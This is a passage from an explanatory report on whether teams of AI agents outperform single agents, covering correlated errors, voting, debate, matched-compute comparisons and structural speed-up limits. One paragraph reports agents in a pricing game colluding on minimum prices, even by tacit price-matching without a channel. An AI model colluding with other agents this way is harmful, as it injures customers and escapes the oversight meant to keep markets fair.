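Averaging several estimates improves accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel. If $n$ agents make estimates with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of agents has errors with correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr]$$

With independent errors the term in brackets would be 1. The team is therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent agents:

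$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

At $r = 0.3$, 45 agents are equivalent to $45/14.2$, or about three, independent agents. Adding more hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/r$, which here is 3.3. If the correlation were 0.1, the same 45 agents would be equivalent to about eight. The value of 0.3 is an illustration, and the true correlation will differ between models and tasks.

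The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates. It would badly underestimate a team that searches for software bugs and can verify each one, because only one agent needs to find each bug. Shared habits still limit such a team, since agents that think alike tend to look in the same places.

Anthropic's experiments show that identical agents can make very similar choices. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) called "mvp-game-loop", though they could have chosen almost any name. In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, more than half of the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images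 by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

Agents can end up acting alike even when their interests conflict. In a pricing game, between three and eight agents sold the same goods, each seeking its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the others, but all do better if they cooperate. Agents playing this game all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which reduced everyone's rewards. Developers therefore can't make agents independent just by preventing them from communicating.

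A branch name isn't a factual error, so these cases can't be used to estimate how correlated agents' mistakes are. Anthropic also expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and won't all run on Claude. The examples are most relevant to checkers that start from the same model and nearly the same prompt as the workers, which is a common and cheap way to build a team.

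### What a mixture of models adds

If shared habits are the problem, a team of different models should do better than a team of copies. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) tested this on seven benchmarks of arithmetic, logic, common sense and medicine. The teams had 2 to 16 agents and used three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The agents either voted once or debated for four rounds. Some teams mixed the models, some gave each agent a different persona, such as "expert mathematician" or "careful logician", and some did both.

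| Team | Voting agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Debating agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best voting accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents | 16 | 16 | 65.5% |
| Different personas | 8 | 12 | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 2 | 76.9% |

Two fully mixed agents thus matched 16 identical ones. Identical teams stopped improving at around four agents and mixed teams at around eight.

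The headline result is less impressive because the score for identical agents is an average over the three models, including the weakest. A mixed pair contains at most two of the models, so its lead of about two points over 16 identical agents could come partly from which models it contains. A fairer test would compare the mixture with 16 copies of the best single model, which a developer would normally choose. The larger gain, from about 65% to 77%, is harder to explain this way, although the stronger models may also account for part of it.

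Yang and colleagues explain the results with information theory. For a question $X$ with answer $Y$, the agents' outputs can remove at most the uncertainty that existed at the start, $H(Y \mid X)$. An output that repeats an earlier one removes nothing further. The researchers therefore count "effective channels", meaning separate sources of relevant evidence. If each channel uncovers a missing piece of evidence with probability $\alpha$, the share of the original uncertainty that remains after $K$ channels is at most

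$$(1-\alpha)^K$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, two channels leave up to 49% of the uncertainty and eight leave up to 6%, so gains are large at first and then shrink. The bound assumes the channels uncover evidence independently, which real agents won't do exactly.

Since nobody can count channels directly without knowing the answer, Yang and colleagues estimate them from how similar the agents' texts are. They convert each output into a vector, compute the similarity of every pair, and scale the resulting matrix so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ add up to 1. The estimate is

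$$K^* = 2^{-\sum_j \lambda_j \log_2 \lambda_j}$$

For $n$ outputs, $K^*$ ranges from 1, when all are the same, to $n$, when they have nothing in common. For two outputs with a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05, and $K^*$ is about 1.2. On ARC, a set of school science questions, $K^*$ for voting teams rose from 1.20 with identical agents to 1.52 with full mixing, while accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5%.

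More varied text doesn't always mean better answers. When the researchers gave debating agents different personas but the same model, $K^*$ on ARC rose from 1.20 to 1.35 and accuracy fell slightly. The most accurate teams had more variety among their correct answers than among their wrong ones. This makes $K^*$ less useful for choosing a team in advance, because a developer who doesn't know the answers can't tell which kind of variety has increased. All the models were small, and none used tools. Larger models from different companies may share more training data and more mistakes, but these experiments didn't test larger models.

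### Whether debate corrects errors or spreads them

Debate gives agents a chance to correct each other, but it also makes their answers less independent. Suppose three agents in a team of five favour a wrong answer and two favour the right one. If the two switch to the majority's answer, the team reports a unanimous result, which looks like stronger evidence than a three-to-two split even though the agents have learned nothing new. Anthropic found that its models understand in the abstract that consensus may not be evidence, but don't act on this without prompting.

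In one set of experiments, Yang and colleagues drew all teams from the same three models and varied only the personas. Debate scored below a simple vote on average at every team size:

| Agents | Vote, same persona | Debate, same persona | Vote, different personas | Debate, different personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.1% | 64.6% | 72.5% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 72.6% | 71.3% | 79.6% | 75.8% |
| 16 | 73.6% | 70.8% | 81.1% | 76.2% |

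The gap varied. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, 16 agents with different personas scored 84.7% in debate and 81.5% in a vote. In the experiments that compared identical teams with fully mixed ones, the best debating teams and the best voting teams scored almost the same. Debate therefore seems to have added little for these models, and sometimes did harm.

Discussion helped more in Pitre and colleagues' debates, where it corrected a wrong majority far more often than it overturned a right one, except on ethical questions. This is probably because agents in some of those debates could contribute evidence from documents. A model with 7 billion parameters and no tools can offer the other agents only another opinion. When an agent can point to a passage or a calculation that the others can verify, they have a reason to change their answers other than being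 outnumbered. The scaffold can also easily record each agent's answer before the discussion starts, so that a later reader can see how much of the agreement was independent.

### A million steps without an error

Very long chains can still succeed if checks are reliable enough and take little enough compute to use at every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, demonstrated this with a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, single models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks, and their success rate fell to zero with more.

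MAKER gives each move to a new agent running GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. The agent receives the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new positions. Several agents work on the same move separately, and MAKER accepts an answer once it is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each agent is right with probability $p$, and in the worst case all wrong agents give the same wrong answer, the chance that MAKER accepts the right move is

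$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect run:

| Required lead in votes | Agents 99% reliable | Agents 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

Raising the required lead by one or two votes makes success nearly certain where failure was nearly certain before. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes for $s$ steps grows roughly as $s \ln s$. With a required lead of three, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

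This works only if the agents vote at every step. If each agent made 100 moves before a vote, and was 99% reliable on each, only about 37% of its answers would be entirely correct. With 1,000 moves, only 0.004% would be, and MAKER would need an enormous number of attempts to find two matching correct answers. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per vote.

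The method also depends on agents making different mistakes. If an agent has only a 40% chance of being right on a step, and the others share one wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right move to 23%. A single such step could ruin the run. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found no step that it got wrong both times. That isn't strong evidence, because at an error rate of about one in a thousand, independent errors would almost never coincide in a sample this small.

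The full run was a better test, and it revealed shared mistakes. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million steps. The researchers counted many more when they accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had got stuck in a confused loop. MAKER therefore discards long or badly formatted answers and prompts the model again, which removed some of these shared errors. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, for tasks where repeating the same prompt to the same model isn't enough.

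### Which real tasks are like this

The puzzle suits MAKER unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. The positions of 20 disks fit into a few lines, so each handoff carries everything the next agent needs, unlike the summaries in the battery project. Each step has a single correct answer under the given strategy, so a program can count votes by exact match. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program could solve the puzzle too, and say they were testing whether language models can carry out a known plan reliably. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into such steps, or would take too much computation to divide. A more general version, in which agents also vote on how to divide the task, had promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

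Some ordinary work comes close to these conditions, such as copying figures from thousands of invoices, converting records between formats and sorting documents by a clear rule. These tasks consist of small steps with answers that agents can compare. Other tasks have a better check than voting. A proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical proof, and Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with GCC. These checks can catch mistakes that the agents share, because a different kind of program does the checking. They still can't establish that the theorem or the test describes what the user wanted.

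In the battery project, agents could vote on the number in a table cell, but they couldn't use exact matches to decide which markets the client should enter, because two good answers might differ in every sentence. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay based on two case studies, makes a similar distinction between kinds of research task. Many evaluations have found that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, but such tests cover only a narrow part of AI research.

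Knowing the plan doesn't always make the remaining work easy to check, either. Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably memorised the human paper they were supposed to match. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt the paper's method and got the best score of any model, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. These agents had to decide which experiment to run next and whether a poor result meant a bad idea, a bug or bad luck. More votes would help with such decisions only if the agents were usually right about them and could recognise when two differently worded answers agreed.

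## Whether teams beat a single agent given equal compute

Voting, reviewing and debating all take extra compute, so a team that beats a single agent may have won only because it used more. Anthropic estimates that teams use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. With ten times the tokens, a single agent could make ten attempts or work for much longer, and either might help as much as adding agents. Anthropic has seen developers spend months building elaborate teams, only to find that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well. Its own research system beat a single agent but used nearly four times as many tokens, so the result doesn't show whether the team would still win with equal compute.

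### What a fair comparison has to match

Many studies compare a team with one answer from one model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-analysed nine studies to see how much this choice of baseline matters. One of them, by Choi, Zhu and Li, tested debates among five agents on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and the debates reached 71.5%. But a vote among the five agents' first answers, before any discussion, reached 74.7%. Comparing the debates only with a single answer would hide the fact that discussion lowered accuracy by about three points.

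Across the studies that allowed this check, teams beat a single answer in 123 cases. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the team was compared with several independent answers from the same model, although most of those 53 advantages were small enough that they could have been due to chance. Compared with independent answers or a single agent on a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and were ahead in only about a quarter of comparisons. These averages don't represent the whole field, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent methods.

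A debate also costs more than the number of calls suggests, because each agent reads what the others wrote. Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and the answer makes up a fraction $r$ of the tokens in an ordinary call. The debate then costs as much as this number of independent answers:

$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

With five agents, three rounds and $r = 0.2$, this is $15 + 8 = 23$. A fair test therefore compares the debate with a vote among 23 answers rather than five.

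Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate between agents with a vote among independent answers, using Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Debate scored 56.7% and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with about 14,000 tokens. The difference in scores could be due to chance, but the debating agents all agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

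A team and a single agent don't always need equal compute for a useful comparison. If the single agent does as well with less compute, the team would have no advantage at equal compute either. But researchers can credit a team's gain to communication only if the single agent had at least as much compute as the team.

No comparison can match everything, since matching tokens, for example, usually leaves time or tool calls unequal. Five agents working for one hour use as many agent-hours as one agent working for five, but they finish four hours sooner, which may be useful even if the result is no better. Anthropic reports that in practice teams often take longer overall because they do so much more work.

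### One agent with the whole thinking budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five kinds of team, matching the number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. Each question requires several linked facts, such as who directed a certain film, which university the director attended, and when it was founded. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. In the sequential team, a planner breaks the question into steps, workers handle one step each and pass on their results, and a final agent writes the answer. In the team with parallel roles, two agents try to answer the whole question while a third collects facts and a fourth looks for pitfalls.

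| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential team | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens the models hardly reason, so the teams' lead means little. At 1,000 the single agent was clearly ahead. At 10,000 its lead over the better teams had shrunk to less than a point, so "outperform" in the paper's title is too strong for large budgets. However, the budget was an upper limit, and single agents often stayed well below it. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly half as many thinking tokens alone as in a sequential team, so even matching the team's score would be a good result for the single agent.

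Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything that a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that a team's agents write on the basis of $C$. Then the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the original material did:

$$I(Y; M) \le I(Y; C)$$

In the battery project, for example, the lead's brief can't contain more information about the client than the client's own words did. But the theorem assumes an ideal reader who uses everything in $C$. A real model with a hundred pages in its context may fail to use a line that it would have used in a two-page extract.

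To test this, the researchers damaged the text that Qwen3 received. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not give the team a similar advantage. This suggests that dividing the work helps most when misleading material surrounds the useful part, though few real documents contain that much random text.

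The theorem also doesn't rule out an advantage for teams whose members hold different information, because no single agent then has all of $C$. But the agents still have to pass that information on. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a four-way choice among five Llama agents, debate led to the right choice 18% of the time, worse than guessing. One agent with all the evidence was right 93% of the time. Replacing the debaters' messages with messages about unrelated problems raised the team's score to 25%, so the other agents' arguments made this small model less accurate.

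### Kim and colleagues' 260 configurations

None of these tests involved tools or long tasks. The broadest comparison that does is by Kim, Gu and colleagues, who first posted it in December 2025 and later published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). They tested three model families, ranging from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in the four team layouts described in the first section, usually with three workers. They ran nine models on four benchmarks and eight models on two more, each in all five setups, for a total of 260 configurations.

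| Benchmark | Type of task | Single-agent success | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 32% | +9% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office work with 16 tools | 63% | +6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
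| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a command line | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. On Finance Agent, success rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with a team, and on PlanCraft it fell from 56.8% to 17.0% in the worst case. The average change across all benchmarks and layouts was −0.3%, which hides these large differences.

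Financial questions divide well among agents. A single agent searched the news, then company filings, and ran short of steps before looking deeply at either. In a centralized team, one worker followed news and regulation, another read the filings, a third looked at the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. PlanCraft tasks don't divide this way. The team assigned separate agents to look up a recipe and check a visible inventory, a job that a single agent finished in three steps.

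The independent layout did worst on five of the six benchmarks, but it has no step for selecting the best output, so this result is weak evidence about independent attempts in general.

### Did the teams really have the same budget?

Kim and colleagues report that every system used about the same number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per trial on average, but other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a centralized team could take 45, with three workers each taking three steps per round for up to five rounds. On average, the single agent took 7 turns and the centralized team took 28.

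The paper's measure of success per 1,000 tokens supports the same conclusion. Single agents scored 67.7 and centralized teams scored 21.5, although their overall success rates were almost identical, at 46.6% and 46.3%. This suggests that the teams used about three times as many tokens.

If so, the teams' losses are more convincing than their gains. Teams that fail on PlanCraft with extra steps are unlikely to do better with fewer. But some of the 81% gain on financial analysis may have come from extra searching, and a single agent with 30 or 40 steps might have found much of the same material. However, the step limits may have hurt some teams, because a worker with three steps per round may have to stop mid-search.

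Two of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, also had only 20 tasks per configuration, so a typical score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano rose from 5% alone to 35% in a centralized team, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 50%. These results are consistent with weaker models gaining more from teams, but each is weak evidence on its own. All the models in the main analysis date from 2025 or earlier.

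### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that adding agents rarely helps once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Intuitively, if a single agent already succeeds on 90% of tasks, a team can improve on it by at most ten percentage points, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

The figure comes from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 results. Leaving out one small term, the predicted effect of a larger team is proportional to

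$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to about 45% success. Above that point the equation predicts that adding agents lowers the score.

The exact threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The results also come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. When the researchers adjusted for this, the second number was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.105$).

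They still call the threshold their most robust finding, because another term that contains single-agent success remained significant ($p = 0.004$). But that term is positive and mainly reflects that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easier for teams. It doesn't show that teams stop helping above a threshold.

The threshold predicted whether teams would help in 94% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The published scores reproduce this figure (15 of 16) if one compares the single agent with the best of its four teams. In all nine cases below the threshold, the best team beat the single agent. But each score is based on 20 tasks and is therefore noisy, so the highest of four team scores will usually beat one single-agent score even if teamwork has no effect. The seven cases at or above the threshold are better evidence, because picking the best of four should have favoured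 the teams there too, yet the best team was ahead in only one.

The full equation predicts a system's success only weakly. It accounts for about 37% of the variation in success among configurations held back from the fitting. A much simpler version, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounts for 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add almost no predictive power. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues described an earlier version that covered four benchmarks and accounted for 51%.

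The equation does better at predicting which layout will perform best. It was right for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice, but these configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest of the data. When the researchers tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation wrongly predicted the hybrid layout each time.

| Model | Single agent | Best team | Relative gain |
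|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | +7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% | +39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | +41% |

The three models had the same score for general ability, but the two that did worse alone gained far more from a team. This supports the threshold as a rough rule. It also shows that a better model may still benefit from a team, because the benefit depends on how well the model does on the specific task alone. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues describe the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems right.

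Two other patterns they report have weaker support. The first is that tasks with many tools are poorly suited to teams, but this effect also disappears once the analysis accounts for the similarity of results within a benchmark. On Workbench, which has the most tools, decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents. The second is a curve in which the number of turns grows roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, which gives about 157 turns for ten agents. They fitted the curve to averages for teams of at most four, so it is weak evidence about larger teams.

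### Two measures of error amplification

The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 quoted in the previous section are not ratios of task failure rates, though they are widely misread that way. Single agents already failed more than half of the tasks, so a team without a reviewer, the kind with the factor of 17.2, would fail less than twice as often even if it failed every task.

These factors come from the traces. Kim and colleagues used the tokens in each trace to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Decentralized teams (7.8) and hybrid teams (5.1) fell between the independent and centralized ones. A separate measure compares how often teams and single agents fail the whole task:

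$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{share of tasks the team fails}}{\text{share of tasks the single agent fails}}$$

The paper puts this at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The overall success rates imply similar ratios. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks and independent teams failed 63.0%, a ratio of about 1.18. For centralized teams, the ratio was 1.01.

Google's January 2026 summary of the research encouraged the misreading by describing error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result and by omitting the task-level figure. The trace-level factor may still help developers find wasted work, but it had no significant effect on success by itself in the regression and is a poor basis for estimating how often a team will fail.

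### Teams that build on each other's discoveries

The strongest evidence for teams comes from the peer teams of Park and colleagues. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, a team of five matched 33 independent agents (6.6 times its size), and a team of three matched 13 (4.3 times its size). The saving in tokens was smaller but still large. To reach the same result, the independent agents needed 4.9 times as many tokens as the team of five and 3.8 times as many as the team of three.

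On two of the games, the researchers also gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves, matching the total for a team of five. On LP85, the team won 65% of the time, while the single agent cleared the opening levels in no more than 10% of its runs. On SB26, the team won 15% of the time, five independent agents won about 8% of the time, and the single agent never won. Agents in these games benefited much more from their teammates' discoveries than from extra moves of their own.

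The result was reversed when five agents had to share the moves normally given to one. The team got no further than the first level of LP85 and the third level of SB26, and the single agent beat it on both. Each agent needed enough moves to discover something before it had anything to share.

These results are narrower than the headline ratios suggest, because the large gains came from the only four of the 25 games that teams solved. Communication raised the furthest level reached on 18 games and lowered it somewhat on seven. The finding that the advantage grows with team size is tentative because it rests on only two sizes.

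Park and colleagues then moved to problems closer to research. In one problem, agents write a program that packs irregular pieces made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle. Twenty teams of three and 60 single agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 for three hours, used the same number of agent-hours in total. The best team scored 0.945, the best single agent scored 0.883, and the previous record was 0.894.

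The traces show that one agent on the winning team had the idea of placing each piece where it touches the most filled squares, but its program was slow and its score barely moved for half an hour. A second agent read the idea in the log, wrote its own version without looking at the first agent's code, and later made a more thorough search fast enough to finish in time. A third agent extended the rule to count contact with the walls of the box. Single agents also tried the idea, but the best of them didn't reach the same quality in three hours.

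In the other problem, four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to build the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. The team got it down to 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461. The team was behind for about the first hour. Near the end, when the team's best program was 1,970 bytes, one agent combined its own 1,993-byte design with a part that another agent had invented and got 1,959. The agent that invented the part then saved the last two bytes.

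For both problems, Park and colleagues report the best run, which suits a search for records but doesn't show what a typical team would achieve. When they extended the packing test to 72 hours, two teams of four reached 0.922 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.910 with Sonnet 4.6. These teams beat the best of 12 single agents (0.893 and 0.891) but fell short of the three-hour record, probably because there were so few teams.

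### Why sharing can save so much time

Suppose a task needs two discoveries, one after the other. Agent A would take 1 hour to make the first and 9 hours to make the second. Agent B would take 8 hours for the first and 2 for the second. Working alone, each would need 10 hours. If A shares the first discovery, B can start on the second after 1 hour, and the team finishes in 3 hours total.

In general, let $X_{ij}$ be the time agent $i$ needs for discovery $j$. Independent agents have to wait until one of them has made every discovery, while a team needs only the fastest agent at each stage:

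$$T_{\text{independent}} = \min_i \sum_j X_{ij} \qquad\qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_j \min_i X_{ij}$$

A team that shares every discovery at once never takes longer than the fastest of the same agents working independently, and with many stages it can finish far sooner. Suppose a task requires ten discoveries, each of which takes an agent an hour on average, with exponentially distributed waiting times. If five agents work for five hours each, the team finishes more than 99.9% of the time, while at least one of the independent agents finishes about 15% of the time.

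Real teams won't do this well. The model assumes that sharing takes no time, that agents recognise a discovery when they see one, and that they keep searching in different ways afterwards. If all five copy the same approach, the team is no faster than one agent. If the task has only one stage, or the agents can't tell whether they have completed a stage, sharing saves no time.

Park and colleagues found something similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line jobs. A single Sonnet 4.6 agent succeeded on 52.5% of them. Two independent agents, counted as successful if either one succeeded, reached 62.4%, and teams of two reached 60.7%. In this benchmark the official test runs only after the agents have finished, and the checks available during the work can be misleading. In one job, the visible check tests whether people can subscribe to a mailing list, but not whether the list delivers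 messages. The comparison slightly favoured the independent agents, because they had two chances to pass the final test while the team handed in a single result. The team was run only twice, so the comparison shows only that any benefit from working as a team was small.

### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Looking for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit, needs little coordination because one agent's missed flaw doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic told 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview to search the same 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings, and gave them a forum. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

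| | Team of 45 | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |

The team found almost 13 times as many flaws with about four times the tokens. But roughly half of its findings were outside the core directories that Anthropic had restricted the independent agents to. Within those directories, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. Much of the team's advantage therefore came from its freedom to search where flaws were easy to find. Anthropic did not test independent agents with the same freedom. They might have found many of those flaws too, though they would probably also have found the same ones repeatedly.

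Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. But the independent agents found only 21 flaws in total, so the team found more than half of theirs. The nine it missed are still a good reason to use both methods when missing a flaw would have serious consequences.

The agents did build their own tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and the team was still finding new flaws at a steady rate when the run ended. Anthropic expects this kind of coordination to overtake uncoordinated search, but the experiment doesn't yet show that it does so with equal compute on the same code.

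### Why the results differ

PlanCraft and ARC-AGI-3 both consist of steps that must come in order, yet teams did badly on PlanCraft and well on ARC-AGI-3. In PlanCraft, an agent can look up the next step, so a second agent has nothing to add. In an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game, an agent may spend hundreds of moves working out what a level requires and can then explain it in a sentence. A team can therefore help even when steps must come in order, if each step takes a long search and the result is easy to pass on.

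Financial analysis didn't require agents to build on each other's discoveries in this way. The parts of the question were separate from the start, so workers could help without a score for their progress or a large budget. Peers who all work on the same open problem depend much more on feedback, because they have to decide whose idea to adopt. The lack of feedback on Terminal-Bench may explain why teams gained so little in both Kim and colleagues' study and Park and colleagues' study, even though single agents in the first study were well below the 45% threshold. Kim and colleagues instead attribute the result to the small number of tools, and neither study tested its explanation.

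Differences in token budget explain much of the apparent contradiction between the two studies. On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents stayed ahead of teams until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues' systems used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, and Tran and Kiela's largest budget was 10,000. The tasks and the ways of counting tokens differ, but the gap is so large that the studies with smaller budgets could hardly have detected the kind of benefit Park and colleagues found.

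A single agent's success rate matters partly because it determines how much extra attempts can achieve without communication. If an agent succeeds half the time and a reliable test can pick out a success, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds 97% of the time, which leaves a team almost nothing to add. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time, five attempts raise that to only 5%. On LP85, where no agent won alone in 64 attempts, sharing partial progress worked far better than using the compute for more independent attempts.

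None of these comparisons covers a project that takes weeks and whose parts depend on each other, such as Cursor's browser or Carlini's compiler. When teams won at equal compute, the task either had parts that workers could handle separately or had a score that any agent could check within minutes. The parts of a large program interact, and its developers may not learn for days whether a design decision was good. Nobody has yet given a single agent the same budget as a team on such a project and compared the results.

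## Limits that follow from the structure of a task

Better agents would write clearer briefs and read their messages on time, which would reduce many of the losses described so far. But some limits come from the task itself and would remain even if the agents were perfect. For example, an agent can't combine findings that nobody has made yet.

### Steps that have to wait

Suppose the battery report takes one agent ten hours. Nine of those hours are reading, which any number of agents can share. The remaining hour is planning at the start and combining the results at the end, neither of which can overlap with the reading. With 100 agents, the reading takes 5.4 minutes, but the planning and combining still take an hour. The whole job takes about 65 minutes, roughly nine times faster than with one agent, and adding more agents can never bring it below an hour. These figures are illustrative,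 as are the other examples in this section that have no named source.

In general, let $p$ be the share of a single agent's time that agents can divide, and $n$ the number of agents. The rest of the job takes as long as before, and the divisible part takes $p/n$. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

$$S(n) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction $p$ of a task can be split evenly among $n$ agents and the rest must be done in sequence, the speed-up can't exceed $1/(1-p)$, however large $n$ becomes. When $p = 0.9$, the limit is 10. Amdahl (1967) made the underlying argument about computers with many processors in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*.

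The law assumes that coordination takes no time. Suppose instead that each agent adds 36 seconds to the job, or 0.1% of the original ten hours, because the lead has to read its summary. If $c$ is this share, the time as a fraction of the original becomes

$$T(n) = (1-p) + \frac{p}{n} + cn$$

Another agent now saves reading time but adds coordination time. The two balance at $n = \sqrt{p/c}$, which here is $\sqrt{0.9/0.001} = 30$.

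| Agents | Time, free coordination | Speed-up | Time, 36 seconds per agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 114 min | 5.3 | 120 min | 5.0 |
| 30 | 78 min | 7.7 | 96 min | 6.3 |
| 100 | 65 min | 9.2 | 125 min | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 61 min | 9.9 | 661 min | 0.9 |

A hundred agents are slightly slower than ten, and a thousand are slower than one. If coordination took a quarter of the time, the best team size would rise to 60 and the speed-up to 7.7, but the ceiling would still be 10. A faster model doesn't raise the ceiling either, because it shortens the hour of planning but speeds up a single agent just as much.

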